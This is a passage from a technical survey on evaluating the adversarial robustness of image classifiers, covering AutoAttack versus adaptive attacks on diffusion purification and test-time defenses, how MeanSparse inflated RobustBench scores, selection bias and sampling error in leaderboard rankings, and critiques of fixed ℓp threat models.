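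Some of the original tests ran AutoAttack on the underlying network and then tried the resulting images on the defended one, which AutoAttack's developers hadn't intended. When AutoAttack fails on an image, it returns the original, so if the underlying network is robust, most of the images in such a test are unmodified. On 1,000 images, Kang's defense had 60.9% accuracy against transferred AutoAttack examples. Croce and colleagues then transferred the highest-loss images APGD had found, whether or not they had fooled the underlying network, and accuracy fell to 52.2%.

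The same problem affected the defense by Mao and colleagues. AutoAttack examples made against the underlying network and transferred to the full defense left its accuracy at 67.0%, while an adaptive attack on the full defense lowered it to 58.4%. To save memory, the adaptive test used groups of 50 images instead of the original 512. The smaller groups may have weakened the defense, although the transferred attack gave nearly the same result as in the original test.

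### Diffusion purification

Randomness and long chains of calculations occur together in diffusion purification, which uses a diffusion model to clean images before an ordinary classifier sees them. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, proposed a version called DiffPure. It first adds noise to the image,

noisy image = √α · x + √(1 − α) · n,

where n is random noise and α gets smaller as the amount of noise increases. If α is 0.9, DiffPure multiplies the image by about 0.95 and adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.32. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, ideally along with the attacker's change. Too little noise leaves the attack in place, and too much destroys the content of the image.

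Nie and colleagues reported that DiffPure, which needs no adversarial training, had 70.64% robust accuracy on 512 CIFAR-10 images at ε = 8/255. They tested it using AutoAttack with EOT, averaging over 20 samples. Its robust accuracy was 5.44 points higher than that of the best adversarially trained network of the same size that used no extra data.

To attack DiffPure properly, a tester needs the gradient through every denoising step. The usual method stores the results of each step, so its memory use grows with the number of steps. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second equation backward through the process. Its memory use stays constant, but the gradient is accurate only if the numerical errors are small.

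Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, tried a cruder method. They replaced the long denoising process with one that removes the same total noise in fewer steps, and calculated the gradient directly through this shorter process. They then tested the attack images on the original defense. This approximate gradient gave a much stronger attack than the adjoint method, whose gradient is exact in theory. Under PGD with EOT, DiffPure kept 46.84% accuracy against the approximate gradient and 74.38% against the adjoint method.

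Lee and Kim also compared AutoAttack with PGD+EOT on DiffPure and on Yoon's defense, which cleans images in a similar way. They ran PGD for 200 iterations with 20 EOT samples, used 512 images, and averaged the results of five runs.

| Defense | Norm and ε | AutoAttack | PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 63.60% | 46.84% |
| Yoon and colleagues | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 59.53% | 33.48% |
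| DiffPure | ℓ2, 0.5 | 81.70% | 79.45% |
| Yoon and colleagues | ℓ2, 0.5 | 79.57% | 73.32% |

The ℓ∞ gaps of 17 and 26 points are far too large to be sampling error. Croce and colleagues had also measured 33.7% on Yoon's defense, with a different attack and 1,000 images, so two teams independently reached almost the same result.

Plain PGD beat an ensemble built around APGD, an improved version of it. One likely reason is that APGD compares losses to decide when to shorten its steps and which image to return to, and random changes in the loss make these comparisons unreliable. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributed the failure of existing automatic attacks to randomness, memory use, and gradients that vanish or explode over many steps.

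BPDA was also a weak attack. GDMP, a related defense, kept 75.59% accuracy against it but only 24.06% against Lee and Kim's attack. BPDA computes gradients as if the purifier did nothing, which is a reasonable approximation for a single cleaning step but apparently not for a long denoising process.

Later studies calculated gradients through the full process. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) did this by storing only some intermediate results and recomputing the others when needed. It also found DiffPure and GDMP less robust than claimed. *ADBM* (2024) reported 45.83% for DiffPure at 8/255. In the same setting, Nie's original test had given 71.29% and Lee and Kim's method 51.13%. These two earlier figures are slightly higher than the ones above, probably because they are for a larger classifier.

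In Nie and colleagues' own tests, DiffPure's accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 70.64% to 39.86% when the denoising steps no longer added randomness. Lee and Kim's 46.84% for the random version suggests that most of this 31-point difference arose because AutoAttack works poorly against randomized defenses, though randomness may also make the defense somewhat stronger, as Nie and colleagues thought.

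Testers of random models must also decide what counts as a mistake. Tramèr and colleagues found that a defense by Li and colleagues misclassified unmodified images 5–10% of the time. An attacker could submit the same image until the model got it wrong. If the chance of error is 5%, the attacker would get at least one error in 20 attempts about 64% of the time, but a test that classified each image once would show an error rate of 5%. A robust accuracy figure for a random model therefore means little unless the tester states how many times the model classified each image and how many errors counted as a success for the attacker.

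### Aggregation that hides gradients

Combining several networks can hide gradients even when each network has useful ones. Verma and Swami trained a set of networks that each answer a different yes-or-no question about the image. Each class has its own pattern of answers, and the defense chooses the class whose pattern is closest to the networks' outputs. Verma and Swami reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031.

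They also reported nearly 40% accuracy at ε = 0.5, where every defense should fail. Tramèr and colleagues took this as a sign of gradient masking and traced it to the code, which squeezed each network's output into the range from 0 to 1, then used a series of logarithms and exponentials to combine the outputs and calculate the loss. Rounding errors in these operations made the gradients unreliable. The team removed the unnecessary operations and replaced cross-entropy with the CW loss, which lowered accuracy to under 20%. Targeting each wrong class from five starting points, and keeping any adversarial example found along the way, reduced it to under 5%. Changing only the loss, as AutoAttack does with DLR, can't recover information already lost to rounding.

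*Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) proposed a more elaborate form of aggregation. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) describes how it works:

1. Shrink the image to several resolutions, add noise, enlarge each copy to the original size and add noise again.
2. Feed all the copies into one network and read a separate set of class scores from several of its layers.
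3. Combine these scores with a rule called CrossMax, which is meant to be harder to manipulate than an average.

The developers' code also makes random changes to contrast and color. An attack has to find a change that works at several resolutions and under different random noise, and that fools enough layers to affect the combined answer. A tester could use EOT for the random steps and, if CrossMax blocked the gradients, calculate them with an average in its place. The tester would still have to run the final images through the full defense, because fooling the simplified version wouldn't prove that they fool the original. AutoAttack has a setting for random models, but it doesn't determine which part of a defense to replace.

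### Checking whether the attack has failed

High robust accuracy can result from a strong defense or a broken attack. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) proposed automatic checks for broken attacks, each linked to a remedy. It divided failures into loss-landscape failures, which come from the model, as when its gradients don't lead the attack to adversarial examples that exist, and attack-optimization failures, which come from the attack's search method or code.

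One of their checks equals 1 if the attack's final image doesn't fool the model but an earlier image in the search did, and 0 otherwise. Suppose PGD finds an adversarial example at step 60 but moves away from it by step 100. Many versions of PGD return only the last image, so the test would count the model as robust even though the attack had already fooled it. Pintor and colleagues found this fault in Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks, four widely used attack libraries. Saving the successful image when it appears fixes the problem. They also pointed out that AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails, which spoiled the transfer tests described above.

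These checks examine how a single attack runs, whereas RobustBench's reliability flag compares Square Attack with the gradient attacks. A tester can therefore use the checks even if every attack fails in the same way. But a value of 0 on this check isn't evidence of robustness, because an attack that never came close to finding an adversarial example would also get 0.

For test-time defenses, Croce and colleagues also recommended transferring attacks from the underlying network, including high-loss images that didn't fool it, and running black-box attacks, both those that use scores and those that use only the predicted class. They advised testers to attack the complete defense with correct gradients whenever possible, adding BPDA or EOT as needed. An adaptive attack that does worse than a non-adaptive one is a warning sign, and they found this in the original tests of two of the nine defenses.

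### What each kind of test does better

AutoAttack is easy to run and repeat, so Croce and colleagues could use it for every entry on RobustBench. Adaptive tests take experts' time, and their results are harder to compare. The attack on Xiao's defense used about two million evaluations per image, while a test of Mixup Inference, another of the thirteen defenses, used only 50 steps of PGD because each step took so much computation. A difference between two such scores may be due more to the testers' choices than to the defenses.

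Adaptive tests also leave more room for mistakes. Hu and colleagues wrote their own version of PGD to test a detector but left out the step that takes the gradient's sign. Without that step, the attack barely changed the image when the classifier was confident, because the cross-entropy gradient could be smaller than 10⁻⁵. At one perturbation budget, the attack succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy and more than 32% with the CW loss. A standard attack would have avoided this error but would still have needed a new objective to get past the detector. Tramèr and colleagues eventually got past it by searching between the original image and a high-confidence adversarial example. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0%, and the detector caught none of the attacks.

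The standard test is easy to repeat, but for the defenses in this section its scores were off by much more than the usual gap between neighboring leaderboard entries. DiffPure's 70.64% would have put it ahead of every CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench in 2022, while its corrected score of 46.84% is only slightly above that of Mądry's 2017 network.

An adaptive step can also be combined with a standard attack. On Kang's defense, AutoAttack left 57.76% accuracy when it used gradients from the adjoint method. Lee and Kim's adaptive step was to get correct gradients by calculating them directly. They then ran AutoAttack again, which left 49.28%, lower than both the 53.69% of the underlying network and the 52.2% left by the transfer attack from Croce and colleagues.

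Lee and Kim's advice to use PGD with EOT and direct gradients is a small standard for testing diffusion-based purification defenses. It makes these defenses easier to compare than separate attacks would, but it doesn't settle how robust they are, since *ADBM* lowered DiffPure's measured robust accuracy by another five points. Tests of defenses that reject images are harder to standardize because the attack needs a different goal.

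It makes sense to run AutoAttack first if the defense allows it. A score near zero shows that the defense is broken, so no expert has to spend weeks attacking it. A high score is fairly trustworthy for an ordinary adversarially trained network. If a high score depends on an unusual component, someone needs to attack that component directly. RobustBench can record the result, as it did for MeanSparse, but someone with the necessary skill still has to volunteer to do the work.

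## Optimizing to the benchmark

A developer can raise a RobustBench score without making a model more robust, even with no intent to cheat. The model may hide its gradients from AutoAttack. The developer may have tried many versions on the test images and kept the one that did best. Or the model may lead the next-ranked model by only a few dozen images, an order that another set of test images could reverse. A stronger attack exposes hidden gradients and fresh test images correct for luck, but neither does both.

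### How MeanSparse raised its score

In *MeanSparse* (June 2024), Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues proposed a small addition to networks that had already gone through adversarial training. They reported that it raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 71.07% to 72.08% for Peng's CIFAR-10 network and from 73.71% to 75.28% for Bartoldson's record network.

The addition works on features, the numbers that a network computes between the image and the final logits. For each channel of features, it uses the mean μ and the standard deviation over many images. It then replaces each feature value a with

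S(a) = μ if |a − μ| ≤ T, and S(a) = a otherwise,

where the threshold T is a multiple of the standard deviation. If a channel has a mean of 2.0 and a threshold of 0.3, a value of 2.2 becomes 2.0, while a value of 2.4 stays at 2.4. Amini and colleagues argued that small deviations from the mean contribute little to the network's accuracy but give an attacker room to work. Erasing them should therefore weaken attacks at almost no cost. Clean accuracy did hardly change, falling from 93.68% to 93.60% on Bartoldson's network.

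The operator also blocks gradients. Moving the feature in the example from 2.20 to 2.21 leaves the output at 2.0, so the slope is zero, which gives APGD no indication that the feature matters. But pushing the feature past 2.3 would make the output jump. Rounding pixels hides gradients in the same way, but MeanSparse hides them only for values near the mean and passes all others through with a slope of 1. The network as a whole still has usable gradients, so it meets RobustBench's entry rules, and AutoAttack still fools it on many images, though some gradient information is missing.

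Amini and colleagues had some evidence that the gain was real. Accuracy also rose under Square Attack, which uses no gradients, and they tried an adaptive attack on a smaller ResNet-18. Neither test was strong enough to confirm the gain. Square Attack is usually much weaker than gradient attacks on adversarially trained networks, so it can't verify an improvement of one or two points. Their description of the adaptive attack doesn't mention BPDA, the usual remedy for a component with zero slope.

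RobustBench lists results of APGD with BPDA for two CIFAR-10 versions of MeanSparse and one CIFAR-100 version. The table below compares these versions with their base models. It also includes the neural ODE entry by Kang and colleagues, which, like MeanSparse, is added to an existing network.

| Addition and base model | Dataset | Base model, best known | With addition, AutoAttack | With addition, best known |
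|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on Bartoldson's network | CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse on Peng's network | CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse on the 2023 network by Wang and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Neural ODE block on Rebuffi's network | CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

In every row, AutoAttack put the modified network one to five points above its base model, and a better attack put it below.

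### The neural ODE entry and the reliability flag

Kang and colleagues designed their block around Lyapunov-stable equilibrium points. A system that starts close to such a point stays close to it, so a small disturbance shouldn't grow. Their defense applies a differential equation to the network's features in the hope that it will absorb the attacker's change.

Adversarial examples made for Rebuffi's unmodified network were enough to correct the score, without computing gradients through this equation. This kind of transfer test is easy to run on any addition to a published model, because the attacker only needs to attack the original.

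RobustBench flags an entry as potentially unreliable when Square Attack finds many images that the gradient attacks missed. The neural ODE entry has the flag in Carlini's copy of the leaderboard, but none of the three MeanSparse entries has it in the April 2026 tables. Under the flag's rule, Square Attack must therefore have found at most 20 such images out of 10,000 on each MeanSparse entry. Attacks with BPDA lowered the score of the version built on Bartoldson's network by 218 images. MeanSparse probably hid enough of the gradient to create a false record, but not enough for a black-box attack to outperform the white-box ones.

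Other developers have avoided this kind of correction by testing their own models with adaptive attacks. MixedNUTS, which combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one, has 70.08% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under standard AutoAttack. Its developers had already reported 69.71% using an adaptive version of AutoAttack, and RobustBench ranks the model by that lower figure.

### What the corrected scores prove

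Both scores are upper bounds on the true robust accuracy, which is at most 73.71% for Bartoldson's network and at most 73.10% for the version modified with MeanSparse. The scores therefore don't prove that MeanSparse makes networks less robust. If the true values were 72.5% and 73.0%, MeanSparse would have improved robust accuracy by half a percentage point, and both published figures would still be correct.

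Testers also ran an extra attack after AutoAttack on the modified networks only, aimed at their weak point, and an extra attack can only lower a score. But newer attacks typically lower the scores of ordinary adversarially trained networks by 0.1 points or less. Peng's and Rebuffi's networks are therefore unlikely to lose more than two points each under further attack, so the additions to those two networks probably did some harm. The deficits of 0.61 and 0.41 points in the other two cases are much weaker evidence of harm. No evidence of the gain originally claimed remains in any of the four cases.

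### Quoting the wrong column

RobustBench still lists 75.28% for MeanSparse in its AutoAttack column, which led Bunzel to name it the most robust CIFAR-10 model two years after the paper came out.

The mistake also affected Bunzel's group of the ten most robust models. The neural ODE model ranks fifth by AutoAttack score but sixteenth by best known robust accuracy, which puts it outside the group. This made little difference to his main subject, the loss of clean accuracy, because replacing the model with the correct tenth entry would lower the group's average clean accuracy only from 93.65% to about 93.52%.

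A wrong record matters more to people comparing new defenses with old ones. A reader who took 75.28% as the record would conclude that the 2025 vision transformer by Wu and colleagues had fallen just short at 74.97%, when it had beaten the best figure that had held up.

### Choosing models on the test set

The CIFAR-10 test images are public, and RobustBench uses the same 10,000 for every model. Developers can run AutoAttack on them as often as their computing resources allow before submitting a model. If they use the results to choose between versions, the chosen version's score will be too high on average, because the choice favors versions that do well on those particular images by chance.

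*MeanSparse* contains direct evidence of such choices. Its threshold has to be large enough to have an effect but small enough to preserve useful features. Amini and colleagues tried a range of values and measured the results on both training and test images. When they trained networks themselves, they kept the version from the epoch (one pass through the training data) that did best on the test set. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted their scaling laws to losses on the test set, but a formula with a few constants can't adapt much to individual images, so this probably caused much less bias.

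A simple calculation gives an idea of the size of the problem. Suppose a developer has k versions of a network that are all equally robust, and any two of them give different results under attack on a share d of the n test images. If the differences are random, the best version will score above the group's true accuracy by about

E_k × √( d / 2n ),

where E_k is the average highest value among k draws from a standard normal distribution. For 20 versions, E_k is about 1.87. If d is 4% and n is 10,000, the winner's score is about 0.26 points too high. With 100 versions, the excess is about 0.35 points. The 4% is an assumption, and versions that differ more would produce a larger bias.

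This is too small to explain the 2.6 points between Peng's 2023 record and Bartoldson's, let alone the progress since 2017, but it is about as large as many gaps between neighboring entries. It also covers only one developer's choices. Researchers across the field have spent years building on whichever methods did best on the same images, and measuring the combined effect would require a new set of test images of the same kind.

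Developers can avoid tuning their own defenses to the test set by holding out some of the training images, making every choice on those, and running the test set once. But a threshold that hides more of the gradient will tend to score better on the held-out images too. A developer who picks the highest score under a fixed attack will then select for what Uesato and colleagues called obscurity, however many fresh images are available.

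### How much of a rank is chance

Even without any selection, a score depends on which images happen to be in the test set. If a model's robust accuracy is p on a random sample of n images, the standard error is

√( p(1 − p) / n ).

For a score of 73% on 10,000 images, the standard error is √(0.73 × 0.27 / 10,000), or 0.44 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.87 points. At 42.66%, the top score on CIFAR-100, the standard error is 0.49 points. This sampling error applies to claims about similar photographs in general, but not to claims about only the 10,000 images tested.

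Comparing two models is more precise than these intervals suggest, because both models face the same images. An image that is hard for one is usually hard for the other, and images on which they agree don't affect the difference. Let b be the share of images that only the first model withstands and c the share that only the second withstands. The difference in robust accuracy is b − c, and its standard error is

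√( (b + c − (b − c)²) / n ).

If two models near 73% robust accuracy disagreed on 10% of the images, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.32 points. If their results were independent, they would disagree on about 39% of the images, and the standard error would be 0.63 points. The 10% is an assumption because the leaderboard lists only totals, but anyone can measure the real figure for two models in the Model Zoo by attacking both.

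If two models disagree on 10% of the images, their scores must differ by about 0.62 points to pass the usual 5% significance test. In the April 2026 table, 13 of the 19 gaps between neighbors in the top 20 are smaller than that. Peng's network leads Wang and colleagues' 2023 network by 0.38 points, or 38 images, which could easily be chance. The models ranked 27th to 33rd are all within one point of each other. Bartoldson's 2.64-point lead over Peng is more than eight standard errors, too large to plausibly be sampling error.

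Amini and colleagues ran no significance tests, but a test would not have exposed the problem with MeanSparse. The modified network is very similar to its base. If the two disagree on only 4% of images, the standard error of the difference is 0.20 points, and the apparent gain of 1.57 points is almost eight times as large. That gain would be statistically significant, but it measured how well AutoAttack worked on the two networks. The deficit of 0.61 points after BPDA would also be significant, at three standard errors, but it is still a difference between two upper bounds on robust accuracy.

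AutoAttack's randomness adds almost nothing to the sampling error of 0.44 points. Its results vary between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.016 points, so the combined error is √(0.44² + 0.016²) ≈ 0.44 points.

Differences in how testers run the evaluation can change a score more than chance does. Two AutoAttack results for Swin-L differ by 0.34 points, more than 20 times the variation between runs. Melamed and colleagues attributed the gap to newer software libraries. Seven entries in the CIFAR-10 table also use a perturbation budget of 0.031, slightly less than 8/255. One of them, by Zhang and colleagues (2021), has 59.64% robust accuracy and ranks just above Carmon's model, which has 59.53% at the full budget. If the accuracy of Zhang's model falls linearly as the budget grows, the smaller budget adds roughly a third of a point to its score, three times its lead. Under the AutoAE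 attack ensemble, Carmon's model ranked above Zhang's.

Each entry is also a single trained network. Training it again with a different random seed would produce a somewhat different score, and the calculations above don't include that variation. Comparing two training methods therefore requires training several networks with each, which few developers can afford for models at the top of the table.

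### Shortened versions of AutoAttack

AutoAttack takes a lot of compute, so some researchers run only part of it, often on fewer images. The table shows how the number of images affects the standard error of one model's score and of the difference between two models' scores. The calculations assume that robust accuracy is 73% and that the two models disagree on 10% of images.

| Test images | Example of use | One score | Difference between two models |
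|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Example in RobustBench's documentation | 6.3 points | 4.5 points |
| 512 | Tests of DiffPure | 2.0 points | 1.4 points |
| 1,000 | Some re-tests of test-time defenses | 1.4 points | 1.0 point |
| 2,500 | A quarter of the CIFAR-10 test set | 0.9 points | 0.6 points |
| 5,000 | RobustBench's ImageNet track | 0.6 points | 0.4 points |
| 10,000 | RobustBench's CIFAR tracks | 0.4 points | 0.3 points |

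An example in the RobustBench documentation, though only a demonstration, shows how misleading a small sample can be. Ordinary PGD on 50 images gives Carmon's model a robust accuracy of 58.0%. This is lower than the 59.53% from a full AutoAttack run on 10,000 images, although PGD is the weaker attack. The next step uses a reduced version of AutoAttack with only two attacks, APGD with cross-entropy and APGD with DLR.

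A paper's main result can also come from a shortened test. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) proposes a new final layer for existing robust networks. Wang, who is not the researcher who led the 2023 work on synthetic images, tested the layer with APGD-CE, APGD-DLR and Square Attack. He left out FAB because it found too few adversarial examples on these models. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 he used a fixed quarter of the test images, and he cut the number of attack steps from 100 to 40. He cited limited computing resources and followed Bartoldson's code in dropping FAB and shortening the attacks. RobustBench lists a full AutoAttack result for Bartoldson's record, so that record doesn't depend on a shortened test.

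| Base model | Dataset | RobustBench, AutoAttack | Wang's test, base model | Wang's test, new final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 74.1% | 76.4% |
| Wang and colleagues (2023) | CIFAR-10 | 70.69% | 71.3% | 72.9% |
| Cui and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 67.73% | 67.7% | 69.8% |
| Jia and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 57.61% | 58.0% | 63.6% |
| Wang and colleagues (2023) | CIFAR-100 | 42.67% | 42.7% | 43.1% |
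| Cui and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 39.18% | 38.6% | 39.4% |
| Jia and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 31.91% | 31.5% | 33.3% |

Wang estimated that his scores were about half a point higher than RobustBench's. That is roughly right for three base models in the table, but two on CIFAR-100 scored about half a point lower. A weaker attack should not lower accuracy on the same images, so the difference most likely comes from the choice of images. Subtracting half a point from his results would therefore not make them comparable with the leaderboard.

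Wang argued that the shortcuts don't affect comparisons within his paper, because he tested every model with the same settings. That is a good argument about the choice of images. With a standard error of about 0.6 points, the gain of 2.3 points on Bartoldson's network is unlikely to be chance, although the gains of 0.4 and 0.8 on CIFAR-100 could be. The argument is weaker for the attack, since 40 steps can be enough for one model and too few for another.

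His final layer is a likely place for such a difference. It compares an image's features with an average for each class and picks the nearest. Part of each average comes from the other images in the same batch, grouped by the original network's predictions, so the averages change abruptly when one prediction flips. Wang recognized that this obscures gradients and warned that a naive test would give a false sense of security. He therefore attacked two stand-ins, the original classifier and a smoothed version of the new one, and tried the resulting images on the full model. He also ran Square Attack directly on the full model. These precautions are sensible and go further than many developers do, but a model whose answer for one image can depend on the rest of the batch doesn't clearly meet RobustBench's rule that the same input must always give the same output.

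One of Wang's ImageNet base models was a MeanSparse network, which he measured at 58.5% before adding the new layer and 60.5% after. His stand-ins replace only the final layer, so the attacks still had to pass through the MeanSparse operator and its zero slopes. Both figures may therefore be too high, for the same reason the CIFAR-10 record was.

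## What a fixed threat model leaves out

RobustBench measures robustness in one narrowly defined situation. The attacker receives a random test image, knows everything about the classifier, and may change the image only within a fixed norm and budget. Each image has exactly one right label, and any other label counts as a success for the attacker. The organizers also fix the dataset, so every CIFAR-10 score comes from images 32 pixels wide. Researchers need such rules to compare models, but real attackers may have more freedom or less knowledge. A classifier in everyday use will also receive other kinds of images.

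Even a minor preprocessing choice can affect the ranking. The ImageNet corruptions track used to enlarge each image to 256 pixels and crop it back to 224, although the images were already 224 pixels wide. When Croce and colleagues removed this step in May 2022, the top two models traded places.

### Do attackers need small changes?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argued that papers on defenses had mostly studied toy problems unrelated to any particular security concern. They listed five levels of freedom that an attacker might have:

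1. Changes that a person can't detect
2. Any change that preserves the content of a given image
3. Any input that looks genuine
4. Any input with the required content, such as an advertisement in a spam email
5. Any input at all

They found plausible attackers for the last four. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to get past an automatic copyright filter, but viewers won't mind odd cropping or a wide border. A spammer can design an image from scratch. A thief who wants to unlock a stolen phone can show its camera anything. But they found no convincing case of an attacker who had to make changes nobody could see.

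Papers on defenses often gave the example of a stop sign altered slightly to fool a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could more easily cover the sign or knock it over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. Designers of self-driving cars have to allow for missing signs anyway.

Even when an attacker wants to go unnoticed, ℓp norms are a poor measure of how visible a change is to people. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to notice, but for most images it is a large change under any ℓp norm.

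An attacker can also submit unmodified images one after another until the classifier makes a mistake. Gilmer and colleagues called this the "test set attack" and noted that many defenses made it easier by lowering clean accuracy. Mądry's CIFAR-10 network has 87.14% clean accuracy, so this attacker would need about eight images on average. The undefended network on RobustBench has about 94.8%, which raises the average to 19.

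Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagreed with his colleagues on this point. He argued that the overall number of errors matters less for security than whether attackers can easily find and repeat them. He proposed choosing a model according to how often its users expect an attack. If attackers supply a share q of the inputs, the expected accuracy is

(1 − q) × clean accuracy + q × robust accuracy.

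If the undefended network always fails under attack, Mądry's network, with 44.04% robust accuracy, is the better choice when q is above about 15%. Bartoldson's 2024 record model has lost much less clean accuracy and is better once q exceeds about 1.5%. The objection about clean accuracy has therefore become much weaker on CIFAR-10. But this calculation assumes that every attacker keeps to the 8/255 budget, the assumption Gilmer and colleagues questioned.

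Croce and colleagues accept part of the criticism. They describe robustness to small ℓp changes as necessary but not sufficient, and say that a good RobustBench score does not guarantee safety in real use. The argument that this robustness is necessary is strongest when the attacker controls the pixels. An attacker who may make any change that preserves the content may also make a tiny one, so a classifier that fails on tiny changes also fails under the broader threat model. The argument applies less directly to someone wearing a disguise in front of a camera, who can't set each pixel value.

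They also list uses of ℓp robustness outside security. For example, robust networks can be better starting points for training on new tasks, and ℓp robustness can help interpret networks and stabilize the training of image generators. These are good reasons to study ℓp robustness, but they don't make the score a better measure of security.

### Can a defender detect the attack?

Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021) objected in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* that AutoAttack changes images so much that a simple detector can recognize the attacked ones. Their detector uses a Fourier transform, which breaks an image into patterns of different spatial frequencies and measures the strength of each. A random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, learns to separate clean images from attacked ones. One version uses only the image, and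 the other uses the network's internal features.

They attacked a WideResNet-28-10 that had received no adversarial training. To score each attack, they multiplied its success rate by the share of its images that the detector missed. The Carlini-Wagner attack, like DeepFool, searches for a small change instead of using a fixed budget. The table gives their main CIFAR-10 results.

| Attack | Fooled the network | Also escaped the image detector | Also escaped the feature detector |
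|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 95.08% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| PGD | 99.27% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| AutoAttack, 8/255 | 100% | 0.00% | 0.33% |
| AutoAttack, 2/255 | 94.41% | 9.75% | 15.11% |
| AutoAttack, 1/255 | 56.39% | 14.85% | 18.79% |
| DeepFool | 100% | 53.33% | 47.00% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 100% | 42.67% | 40.67% |

FGSM and PGD were as easy to detect as AutoAttack, so the problem isn't specific to AutoAttack. The budget is a more likely cause, because an undefended network fails after very small changes, and an attack that moves many pixels by the full 8/255 changes the image far more than necessary. The detector missed more of AutoAttack's images at smaller budgets, although AutoAttack never did as well as the two attacks that look for small changes.

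The detectors also mistook some clean images for attacked ones. If each test contained equal numbers of clean and attacked images, the reported scores imply that the feature detector wrongly flagged about 6% of clean images in the AutoAttack test at 8/255 and about half in the DeepFool test, where it did no better than guessing.

Lorenz and colleagues also found AutoAttack easier to detect at higher resolution. On ImageNet pictures 32 pixels wide, 11.00% of its attacks fooled the network and escaped the image detector, compared with 4.33% at 64 pixels and 0.67% at 128. DeepFool's share stayed at about 50% at all three sizes. They concluded that CIFAR-10 results might not generalize to practical uses with larger images. The experiment supports this for detection, but it included no robust networks, so it doesn't show whether a defense that works on small images fails on large ones.

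Their attacks came from standard software, and none tried to avoid the detector. Gilmer and colleagues had already explained that the defender has a large advantage if the attacker must go first, because an attack that ignores the detector produces images with a particular statistical pattern, which the defender can learn to recognize from examples. An attacker who knows the detector can search for an image that fools both the detector and the classifier. Carlini and Wagner had broken many detectors this way by 2018, and Tramèr and colleagues later attacked Roth and colleagues' detector the same way.

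RobustBench assumes an attacker with full knowledge of the defense, including any detector. These experiments don't show that the Fourier detector would withstand such an attacker, and the record of earlier detectors suggests that it wouldn't. Detection is more useful against attackers who run standard software and can't study the defense. Lorenz and colleagues' results give good reason to think that RobustBench provides little information about attackers of that kind.

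### The risk of testing with a weaker attack

Some researchers avoid AutoAttack because it is too strong for their purpose. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of what makes image classifiers well behaved, cites the criticism by Lorenz and colleagues and uses a combination of FGSM and PGD instead. AutoAttack had reduced nearly all models without adversarial training to below 10% accuracy, which left little basis for ranking them. This is a limitation of testing with a fixed budget.

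A tester can make the test easier by reducing ε, which gives the attacker a smaller set of images to search. Using a weaker attack instead brings back the overestimates of robustness that AutoAttack was meant to prevent.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, measured how misleading a short attack can be as a test of robustness. The "budget" in the title is the number of attack steps, and ε stays the same. They tested 42 pretrained image encoders, which are networks that turn a picture into a list of features. The encoders were widely used models of many types, not entries from RobustBench. They trained a simple final layer on each encoder to classify photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. They set ε at only 0.25 under ℓ2 so that a short attack would leave enough images correctly classified to compare the encoders.

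An ordinary ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, kept 60.1% of its correct answers after ten steps of PGD but only 8.4% after 200. DINO ViT-S/16, a smaller transformer, lost only 2.0 points from the extra steps. Of the 42 encoders, 17 lost at least 20 points. An encoder's score after ten steps did not predict how much it would lose (rank correlation −0.006).

Huang and colleagues found a better warning sign in the results of the short attack. The margin is the correct class's logit minus the logit of its closest rival on the clean image. Let D₁ be the amount by which a one-step attack lowers the margin, D₁₀ the amount after a ten-step attack, and L the drop that a one-step attack would cause if the network were linear. They define drift as

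drift = (D₁₀ − D₁) / L.

Suppose an image starts with a margin of 8. The linear estimate L is 4, one step lowers the margin by 3, and ten steps lower it by 7. The image is still classified correctly, with a margin of 1. Its drift, the extra reduction from the later steps divided by L, is (7 − 3)/4 = 1. More steps may well lower the margin enough to cause a mistake. Across the 42 encoders, median drift had a rank correlation of 0.811 with the later loss.

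Drift can help a tester choose which encoders to attack for longer. The ten-step attack took 2.15 GPU-hours for the whole group, and the 200-step attack took 41.03. If a tester had time to run the 200-step attack on only 11 encoders, choosing those with the highest drift would find 11 of the 17 fragile ones, while choosing those with the highest scores after ten steps would find five. However, the 200-step result is only an upper bound, so low drift is not evidence that an encoder is robust.

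### Other kinds of changes

According to Gilmer and colleagues, the researchers who first measured errors within a norm ball intended it as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate. They hoped a solution would carry over to other problems. But evaluation turned out to be hard, and the best solutions came from training directly on the kind of perturbation used in the test.

Gilmer and colleagues tried two other changes on Mądry's MNIST network, then the best defense for that dataset under ℓ∞. The first changed the background in any way but left the digit and nearby pixels alone. Every digit stayed readable, but the network's accuracy fell to 0%. The second drew a line across the image at a random angle. The attacker did not have to access the network's weights and typically needed only six attempts to cause a mistake.

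Raising ε would not solve this problem. The background changes were so large under every ℓp norm that a ball big enough to include them would also contain images of other digits. No single label would be correct for every image in such a ball. Defending against background changes requires a different definition of which changes are allowed.

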